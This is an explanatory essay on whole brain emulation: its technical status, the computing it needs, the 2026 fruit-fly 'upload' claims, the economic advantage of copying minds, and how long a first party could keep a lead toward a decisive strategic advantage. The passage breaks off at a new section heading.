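# The first party to control whole brain emulation: advantage, behaviour and governance

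## What is whole brain emulation, and what would it mean to be first?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's mind into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described the basic idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. Researchers would scan the structure of one brain in detail and build a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. The field still uses the roadmap's definitions, though many writers call the technology "uploading". One running copy of such software is an emulation, and all the emulations that descend from one scanned person form a lineage.

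Nobody has emulated a human brain. Who might do it first matters because software is easy to copy. A party with one working emulation of a good engineer could run many copies of it, given enough computers. That might give the party an economic or military advantage over everyone without emulations. The evidence about the size of this advantage consists of arguments, simple models and historical comparisons, since there is nothing yet to measure.

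A simulation of a brain need only match the brain's outputs, while an emulation must also match the internal process that produces them. Sandberg and Bostrom formalised this by describing a brain as having a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and producing outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow, so no copy could track its original forever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain, so that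 the copy does something the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked the model about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Whether an emulation would be conscious matters less here, because the advantage to its owner depends on what it can do.

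### The three steps

The first step is to scan a brain, and the established method destroys it. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but reveal little about the molecules in them. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve the synapses while chemical labels mark particular proteins.

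The next step is to convert the scan into a model. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. A simulation also needs the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, and much of that information has to come from recordings of living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording as a separate capability, alongside mapping and simulation.

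The last step is to run the model on a computer, with a real or simulated body and an environment to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the body and environment would be comparatively easy to simulate. They estimated that simulating an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain would need. They also expected that a new emulation might need practice to control its unfamiliar body.

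None of this requires a theory of thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) likened emulation to porting software to a new machine. A programmer can rewrite the old program from scratch, which requires knowing how it works, or make the new machine handle the old program's language, so that the program runs whether or not anybody understands it. In a brain, the "language" is the local behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells, meaning how each unit's state changes when its neighbours act on it. If neuroscientists model each kind of unit well enough, and record every unit's state and connections, the behaviour of the whole should follow. Hanson thought that a good enough model exists because physics is local and finite and brain states are stable against small disturbances, but he allowed that the model may be hard to find.

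The comparison makes the project look easier than it is in one respect, because a programmer usually has a manual for the language, while neuroscientists are still working out the equivalent for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation needs some functional understanding, enough to recognise which data matter and to test whether the result is right.

### How much detail, and how much computing

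Nobody knows how small the units must be, and the amount of computing required depends on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a few functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table gives the eight for which they estimated both memory and speed, for one human brain running in real time. Their figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
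|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
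| 9 | Also the location of those complexes in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll, most of the experts at the 2007 workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would suffice, a range that spans a factor of ten million in processing speed. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated price trends for supercomputers and for ordinary machines to estimate when a million dollars would buy enough processing for each level. They got 2019 to 2042 for level 4, 2033 to 2068 for level 5 and 2044 to 2087 for level 6.

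In 2008 the two expected progress to be limited mainly by raw computing power and money for scanning. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simple model neurons would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can deliver. The same brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, and the largest such processor had 288 gigabytes. The main hardware limits are now memory and the links between processors, and the shortage of data for building the models is a worse problem.

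### Where the science stands

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later no one has emulated it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues count as a significant advance, joins 136 of the neurons to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their model neurons against electrical measurements for five cells and inferred the rest. One experiment helps to explain the slow progress. When researchers activated neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells, signals often travelled by routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside the synapses. No existing simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, the most numerous of these molecules.

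Zebrafish larvae have around 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so microscopes can follow activity in about 80 percent of the brain at once, though usually too slowly to record individual spikes. Several teams have imaged the whole larval brain finely enough to see synapses, and in 2025 people were still correcting the tracings of its neurons. Models of the fish reproduce single functions, such as holding the eyes steady or swimming along with a moving scene.

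The fruit fly offers the best support for the porting idea. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a map of an adult fly brain with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a model in which every neuron has the same electrical properties and each connection's strength is its synapse count times one constant (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Although the model is crude, it predicted which neurons respond to sensory stimuli and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. Wiring therefore carries a good deal of information about function, at least in an animal whose brain varies little between individuals and relies less on learning than a mammal's.

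The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Recordings of mouse brain activity reach about a million neurons, or one percent of the total. The best human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Its makers had fully corrected 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain at comparable resolution would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

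More microscopes would close only part of the gap, because an emulation also requires data on how neurons behave. A laboratory can spend years imaging preserved tissue, but it has to record activity while the brain is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring how neurons behave from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably. They propose learning to do this in worms, fish and flies, where both kinds of data are obtainable. Current models also mostly omit the chemicals that shift the brain between states. Even a minimal emulation, by their definition, must include lasting changes in the connections between neurons, without which an emulated worker could learn nothing new.

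### The uploaded flies of 2026

Two bursts of publicity in 2026 suggested much faster progress. In March Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed beside a display of its brain activity, and its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, explains that the company had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the program read a few hand-picked output neurons and turned their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "groom", which controllers already trained to walk and groom then carried out. A real fly uses some 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to do this, and the model included none of them. A three-line script that made the fly groom if dusty, feed if there was sugar and otherwise walk would have produced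 much the same video.

Eon Systems' engineers were more careful than their chief executive, describing the fly as a work in progress and a first step in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, complained publicly that it had ignored his advice not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that within two weeks another team got a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a fly's body. If the wrong animal's wiring can do that, lifelike movement on a screen is poor evidence of emulation.

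Eon also intends to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Only 0.2 percent of a mouse brain had been mapped by 2025, so the plan has very little support so far.

The second burst followed the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This map does include the nerve cord, an advance for anyone who wants to connect a brain to a body. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the fly "playing" computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Carboncopies,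 a foundation that promotes emulation research, has called for agreed success criteria. Without them, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a group that attracts attention is actually ahead.

### The main doubt

Every question about a first mover depends on human emulation being possible. The main doubt is whether brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a model can safely ignore a system's small parts. A physicist can predict how a laser behaves without following its atoms, but the small parts of a turbulent fluid cannot be ignored. If brains are like turbulent fluids, so that events among single molecules regularly change what a person does, no practical model would count as an emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the project would then fail. The evidence is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it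 senses, and predictions from the worm's wiring failed because of its extra chemical signals. Yet brains keep working despite a lot of internal noise, and the fly model got real circuits right with almost all the detail missing. These results give little indication of whether a copy would keep a person's memories and skills.

### Three senses of "first"

If the doubt proves unfounded, a party could be first to produce a working human emulation, first to produce one that earns enough to cover its running costs, or first to run emulations in large numbers. Different parties could reach these milestones at different dates.

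By the roadmap's criteria, a working emulation behaves recognisably like a particular person and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. It might run very slowly on a computer the size of a building and earn nothing. To be profitable, it must do a job for less than the job is worth. A million-dollar machine that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before electricity, which some professionals earn. A billion-dollar machine costs $200 million a year, which hardly any worker could earn back. On the price trends in the roadmap, a thousandfold fall in computing costs takes 11 to 19 years, so if computing is the last obstacle, a working emulation could come more than a decade before a profitable one. If scanning or neuroscience is the last obstacle, which looks likelier on the evidence from 2025, computers may already be cheap enough when the software first works. This situation, called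 a hardware overhang, would bring the three events close together.

The cost of the first working emulation is hard to estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues put reconstruction at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the hundred billion neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion, more than any government or company could plausibly spend. If the cost fell another thousandfold, to $10 billion, a large state, an alliance or one of the biggest technology companies could afford it. Recruiting researchers is a smaller obstacle for a rich sponsor, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

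Hanson expected investors to fund emulations as soon as the emulations could work for wages, and he pointed out that a copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. A startup with ordinary investors could pay for that stage. A state might not wait for emulations to become profitable, because even one that loses money can be worth having for weapons research or codebreaking. Running many emulations favours whoever owns or can commandeer data centres, and a small laboratory that made the scientific breakthrough might have to rent them from a company or government with its own plans.

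The leader is the first party to have working, useful human emulations, and the follower is the second. The lead is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it.

A lead might end in what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. A leader could be first in all three senses and still lack this advantage, for instance if its rivals could do it unbearable harm.

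A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, whether democratic, tyrannical or something else. A party with a decisive strategic advantage could impose one, or states could create one by agreement.

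## How large an advantage would copying minds give?

A leader with one working emulation could copy it, run it faster or slower, and save it to restore later. No employer can do this with a human worker. How much this would help depends first on how many emulations the leader's computers can run, and plausible estimates for the same machines range from less than one to a hundred thousand.

### How many minds would fit

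Suppose the leader owns 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10²⁰. In 1994 Hanson assumed that one mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at human speed. If so, the leader can run 100,000 minds at once, but Hanson used the number to work out the size of a robot body and did not defend it as an estimate. If a mind needs 10¹⁸, the roadmap's figure for a model of every neuron's firing and every connection (level 4), the leader can run 100. If it needs 10²², the figure for a model that adds the currents within each neuron (level 5), the leader can run one mind at a hundredth of human speed.

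Each mind also has to fit in memory. If each chip has 288 gigabytes, like the largest processor that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed, the leader has 28,800 terabytes in total. Hanson paired his speed figure with 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) of fast memory. The table compares the two constraints.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds that processing allows | Memory for one mind (terabytes) | Minds that memory allows |
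|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Hanson, 1994) | 100,000 | 125 | 230 |
| 10¹⁸ (roadmap, level 4) | 100 | 8,000 | 3 |
| 10²² (roadmap, level 5) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 |

In the first two cases, memory runs out long before processing does. There is only enough memory for as many of Hanson's 100,000 minds as a medium-sized engineering firm has staff, and for three of the 100 minds at level 4. The idle processors could in principle run those three about thirty times faster than a human.

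The roadmap's memory figures may be too high. A human brain has roughly 1,400 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Scaling up the mouse estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues by that factor gives 1,400 to 2,900 terabytes for a human brain, so the leader would have room for ten to twenty minds. Copies of one person might also share some memory, since they start with identical wiring, though each copy's synapses would change as it learned.

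Communication between chips is another constraint. At level 4 a single mind would fill about 28,000 chips, and a spike in one neuron may have to reach thousands of others on different chips. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) reports that simulating networks on this scale requires careful management of both communication and memory. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, and the human cortex has somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion. But a simulation of that size, while it tests the hardware, doesn't show that anyone can reproduce a particular person's wiring.

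Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that size could power about 470,000 chips, nearly five times as many as the imaginary leader owns. With 288 gigabytes of memory each, those chips could hold about 1,100 of Hanson's minds, or 17 emulated at level 4. A leader who somehow achieved human emulation on 2026 hardware might therefore have very few copies.

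If scanning and neuroscience instead take decades while computers keep improving, hardware overhang would let the leader go from one working mind to thousands without building anything. Bostrom adds that programmers would have had little reason to make the code efficient in that case, and may find large savings soon after the first success. He also suggests that customised chips could improve performance by another factor of ten to a hundred. If gains like these cut both memory and processing requirements a hundredfold, the leader could run about 360 minds at level 4 instead of three.

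### Faster minds

Hanson (2012) argued in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that the cost of running an emulation should rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. On that assumption, a computer that runs 100 minds at human speed could instead run one mind 100 times faster, for the same total hours of thought. Extra speed is more useful than extra minds when each step of a job depends on the one before. One programmer at 100 times human speed would finish a two-year project in about a week, whereas 100 programmers at human speed would spend much of their time dividing up the work and making the pieces fit together.

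Management is one job of this kind. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three layers contain 21 people, who spend much of their time in meetings. Hanson proposed replacing all 21 with one emulation running 21 times faster.

The assumption that cost rises linearly with speed is plausible only while the hardware can keep up. Running a mind 100 times faster means sending the same signals between the same chips 100 times as often, and the links between chips are already a bottleneck. Distance also matters, because a signal's travel time feels longer to a faster mind. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 16 times human speed can hold a natural conversation across about 1,000 kilometres, but those running at 256 times human speed can do so across only 60 kilometres. A leader would therefore have to run most of its fast workers in one place.

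Hanson also warned in 1994 that early emulations would gain little from extreme speed in most jobs, because their colleagues and the physical processes they managed would still move at human pace. The most likely exceptions are mathematics, software and design, because people in those fields can work for long stretches with only a computer.

### Workers who arrive trained

A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a copy of an emulated engineer starts with everything the original knew. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described how an employer would train a few machine minds intensively and then copy the best of them. A leader that suddenly needed 200 chip design specialists would have to train only one. If that one studied at ten times human speed, a two-year course would take about ten weeks.

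That works best for knowledge that comes from books. Hanson noted in a 1994 article that jobs differ and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be ordinary humans. He also suggested that a mind's capacity might be limited, so an emulation might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. An employer could go back to a copy saved before the decline, but would lose whatever the emulation had learned since.

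### Saving a worker at her best

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explains how saved states could raise output further. He starts from the observation that people's productivity varies a great deal from hour to hour.

Suppose an emulated programmer is at her sharpest at ten o'clock one Tuesday morning, when she is rested, interested and free of distractions. Her employer regularly saves her state and measures her work, so it can identify that moment and keep the file. When a short task comes in, the employer starts a copy from the file, gives her the task, collects the result and deletes her. The hardware is then free for another copy, who starts in the same state. If a job will outlast the peak, one copy first learns the background and the employer saves her state. Further copies started from this new file then do the job in short pieces.

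Shulman thought that running copies from a saved state might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour, because the copies would never be tired, bored or asleep. He gave no calculation, but the gain can be roughly estimated. An emulation who leads an ordinary life works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours a week that she occupies her hardware. Copies from a saved state could work all 168, which is 4.2 times as many. If the emulation instead worked every waking hour and slept eight hours a night, the copies would work only 1.5 times as many hours as she did.

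Avoiding fatigue adds only a little. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, quotes his figure that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent a minute, which leaves a worker only 6 percent below her best after an hour. The gain could therefore go far beyond fourfold only if her work at her best moments were much better than her work on an ordinary good morning. That may be true of creative work, but creative work is also the hardest to fit into an hour.

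The method suits jobs where little needs to be remembered from one task to the next. The essay's example is a surgeon who performs several unrelated operations a day. In Hanson's 2012 talk, a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, after which all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers working only two hours a day, although together his copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing. The method is poorly suited to getting to know a client or puzzling over a theory for a year, because a deleted copy's experience is lost except for what she wrote down.

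A leader who ran one-hour copies continuously, one after another, would delete 8,760 a year for each mind the hardware could run at once. With room for 230 minds, the leader would delete about two million copies a year, and with room for 100,000, 876 million. How bad this would be depends on whether ending an hour-old copy is more like killing someone or more like making her forget an hour. This practice also requires copies who accept deletion, as the members of what Shulman calls a superorganism would.

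### Experiments on copies

The peak-state method raises output once, and Shulman expected more from improvements that build on one another. An employer could teach thousands of copies of the same emulation by different methods, test them, start the next round from the best, and delete the rest. Because the copies would start out identical, any consistent difference in results would come from the teaching, which trials in human schools can't guarantee. If each round raised productivity by 2 percent, 35 rounds would double it.

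The same procedure could test changes to the brain itself. Programmers could alter the software to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change. *Book Review* points out that they could apply a stimulant's effect to only one region of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. Hanson is more cautious about the likely gains, and assumes in *The Age of Em* that emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks because brains will still be poorly understood. This seems the safer assumption for a first leader, since redesigning a mind probably requires a theory of how it works, even if copying one may not.

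Experiments also take computing power away from other work. A leader with enough hardware to run 230 minds could test 23 teaching methods on ten copies each, but would have no copies left for anything else. Trials on thousands of copies are realistic only with a large hardware overhang. Such trials could give the leader an advantage that rivals would find hard to reproduce, since some of the methods may depend on quirks of the brain that the leader scanned.

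### Buying computing power cheaply

A leader without enough chips could rent more, and Bostrom has pointed out that it might get them cheaply. Suppose the hardware for one mind costs $10 an hour in its ordinary uses, and an emulated engineer produces work worth $100 an hour. If many firms had emulations, they would keep renting hardware as long as it was profitable, pushing the price up towards $100. A leader with no such competitors would only have to outbid the ordinary users. It might pay $11 and have $89 left to spend on more copies.

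Economists call a buyer's power to hold down prices monopsony. The leader would have only some of this power, as Bostrom says, because other people want computers too. Companies that train artificial intelligence already bid for the same chips, so $10 may be an optimistic starting point. The price would also rise as the leader's market share grew, and a data-centre owner who discovered what the machines were doing could demand more. The discount is therefore likely to be largest while the leader is small and its customers and suppliers know little about it. A state could avoid the market by commandeering the machines.

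### Could the economy double in weeks?

All of these methods help a leader do more with the computers it has or can rent. Hanson's growth argument concerns emulations that help to produce more computers, which then run more emulations. At present, machines can be produced much faster than people, and extra machines are worth less and less without people to use them. Hanson remarked in his 2012 talk that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth in this way. Labour also accounts for most of the economy, with about two thirds of income in rich countries going directly to wages.

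Hanson's estimates of the resulting growth vary widely with the method he uses. He based the fastest on past changes in growth rates. In IEEE Spectrum he reckoned that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. He inferred that another similar transition would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. His arithmetic is slightly off, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. A larger weakness is that the pattern rests on only two transitions, with very rough figures for the earlier one.

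The other estimate, which Hanson intended to be conservative, comes from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, where he adapted a standard model of economic growth. Output Y is given by

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as buildings and machinery. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Human-level machines enter as part of labour, so that L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. While U is zero, the economy's steady growth rate is

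g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years (p of about 35 percent). The formula then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, and output doubles in 16 years.

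Once machines can do human work, labour becomes another thing that computers supply. Its exponent α moves from the slow-growing population to the fast-falling price of computers, and the formula becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

This gives growth of 45 percent a year, so output doubles in 18 months. The numerator has grown because labour is now getting cheaper as quickly as computers are. The denominator has shrunk from 0.48 to 0.23 because each increase in output can pay for more of nearly every input to production.

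The result is sensitive to the inputs. Raising the exponents by a fifth, with slower general technology growth to keep today's growth rate the same, brings the doubling time below six months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, a small reduction in human labour's share was enough to make growth accelerate without limit. Shulman, relying on Hanson's work, wrote that economies might double every few weeks or less. The basic model does not yield doubling times that short, and Shulman's figure fits the historical extrapolation much better.

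The difference between the two estimates matters greatly for a single leader. Suppose the leader starts with 1 percent of world output and everyone else's output stays constant. The leader would need about ten years to match the rest of the world combined if its output doubled every 18 months, but less than seven months if it doubled every month.

### What would slow it down

Hanson's model assumes that new capital appears instantly and never wears out. That simplification is reasonable for an economy that doubles every 16 years, but it matters a great deal when the claimed doubling time is shorter than the time needed to build a factory. In *The Age of Em*, as quoted in *Book Review*, he offers some evidence that production can be quick, noting that machine shops today take one to three months to make machines equivalent to their own. But a chip factory takes years to build and depends on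 specialised equipment from many suppliers, so a leader that had filled every available chip with emulations would have to wait for more. Emulated engineers might shorten the wait, but the existing chips would limit how many of them could work on the new plants.

Energy sets a similar limit. A leader that began with one site the size of Colossus 2 and doubled its computing power every week would have about a thousand times as much after ten weeks. If it used electricity no more efficiently than at the start, it would then need about 950 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Efficiency would improve, but power stations and transmission lines would still take time to build.

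Faster thinking does not speed up the physical processes that experiments depend on. Fast minds can plan a drug trial in an afternoon, but patients take as long as ever to recover or fall ill. A leader with enough laboratories could run many experiments at once, but this helps little when the result of one determines the design of the next.

Even purely mental work can be divided among copies only so far. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, a thousand copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one worker, because that tenth takes as long as before. Faster minds can shorten that tenth if it consists of thinking, but not if it consists of waiting for a material to cure or a customer to reply.

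When a questioner at Hanson's 2012 talk raised a similar doubt, asking whether such rapid growth would tear society apart, he answered that the economy can grow only as fast as people and emulations can adapt to change. That is sensible, but it means the forecast of weekly doubling holds only if they can adapt that fast. He was also describing a competitive world after the transition had settled. These limits would be tightest in the first months, when a leader would have few emulations and its suppliers and customers would be human.

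Copies of one person also tend to think alike. Hanson expected this to put large families of copies at a disadvantage in creative trades, and it would hamper research, where progress often depends on somebody noticing what everyone else has missed. If the errors in n people's judgements have a correlation of r, averaging their opinions is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.5, a thousand copies are as good as about two independent advisers. Training would help, since copies who had spent years in different fields would know different things, and Bostrom suggests that a single scanned brain might be enough to capture most of the economic gains. Hanson thought that having a million copies would make an emulation try harder to be different. A cautious leader would still scan several people and choose ones who tended to disagree.

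## How long could one party stay ahead?

The leader has these advantages to itself only until a follower gets working emulations too. Nobody knows how long that would take, so estimates usually start from technologies that rivals raced to build. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists six from the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to develop each of them.

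| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
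| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36-month gap given for the fusion bomb doesn't match the dates given with it. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew only part of its energy from fusion. It did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, and the 36 months evidently run to that later test. The length of a lead in emulation would also depend on which milestone is counted, because a rival might have one slow, unprofitable emulation years before it had a workforce of them.

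These gaps show how fast a superpower can follow when it is already trying hard. Other countries took much longer. China first launched an astronaut in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. Monopolies in earlier centuries could last longer still. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years by threatening to execute anyone who revealed the method.

Cryptography is a closer parallel to software. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. They kept the ideas secret, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978, so the lead lasted only a few years.

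Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. Better surveillance might shorten them, but he doubts they would disappear. Some project will have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that had backed a worse approach could need many months to switch even if it could see exactly what the leader was doing.

### What a lead is worth

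Suppose each side's output doubles every d months once it starts using emulations, both start with the same output, and the follower starts L months after the leader. The leader will have had L/d more doublings, so its output will be 2^(L/d) times the follower's. This ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling at that rate.

The table applies this to the Cold War gaps at three doubling times: about 15 years (today's rate), 18 months (Hanson's conservative growth model), and one month (the slow end of his estimate from past changes in growth).

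| Lead | Output doubles every 15 years | Every 18 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.02 | 1.17 | 16 |
| 36 months | 1.15 | 4 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 49 months | 1.2 | 6.6 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 60 months | 1.3 | 10 | 10¹⁸ |

At today's growth rate, a five-year lead makes the leader only about a quarter larger than the follower. This fits the history of most inventions. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, points out that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change and every developed country has electricity today. If growth sped up to a doubling every month, a four-month lead would make the leader 16 times the follower's size.

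The largest numbers in the right-hand column are impossible. A project that began with output of $1 billion a year and doubled it 49 times would produce over five billion times today's world output. Physical limits would stop it much earlier. The formula therefore works only while both sides have room to grow. Once the leader runs short of chips, electricity or ideas, the follower begins to catch up. Bostrom expects a similar slowdown in software, since improvements should get harder once programmers have removed the obvious inefficiencies.

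Assuming a constant doubling time can also underestimate a lead, because growth might speed up. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first starts down the other side. In his example, an artificial intelligence takes nine months to go from human-level ability to driving most of its own progress, and three more to far exceed the combined ability of humanity. A project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. Emulated programmers who made emulations cheaper to run could cause a similar acceleration, though chip supply would limit it.

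Relative size also leaves out the quality of technology. Shulman and Armstrong, discussing an arms race in artificial intelligence, argue that if research became fast enough, a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind. The same reasoning applies to a leader with thousands of emulated researchers.

### Starting small

To dominate the world, a leader has to outgrow both its closest rival and everyone without emulations. Most projects would start very small. A project with $1 billion a year, in a world economy of about $100 trillion, would have to grow by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings, to match the rest of the world.

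Seventeen doublings would take 17 months at one a month and about 25 years at one every 18 months. Three of the six Cold War leads lasted longer than 17 months, and none came close to 25 years. A four-month lead would be enough only if output doubled every week. A state that could put $1 trillion of computers and other resources to work would need only about seven doublings. This is one reason to worry more about a large state than about a startup.

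The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation about AI in a guest argument in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He added in a comment that even this gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

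Christiano argued more broadly that small groups seldom keep a technology to themselves. Unless its advantage is overwhelming, a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It also usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology, because the technology is then used on a larger scale. In wartime the gain from selling might not justify arming an enemy, but he expected allies to share the technology until only a handful of factions remained.

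Christiano also thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its property seized than to seize other people's. He thought machine intelligence was better suited to production than to war, which also requires soldiers and expensive equipment. One commenter objected that a project need not match half the world's output if it can defeat the right armies or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, but he accepted that a sudden change in what is valuable could create an exception. If emulation made computers and software far more valuable overnight, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

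The seizure argument is convincing for a company, because its computers and staff are in some country where the police can reach them. But confiscation would give the lead to a government with far more money and computers than the company. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to success, and Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, called it absurd to think they would knowingly leave such a firm in private hands. Christiano's reasoning is therefore a reason to think a corporate takeover less likely, but it does little to rule out a national one.

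### What would shorten the lead

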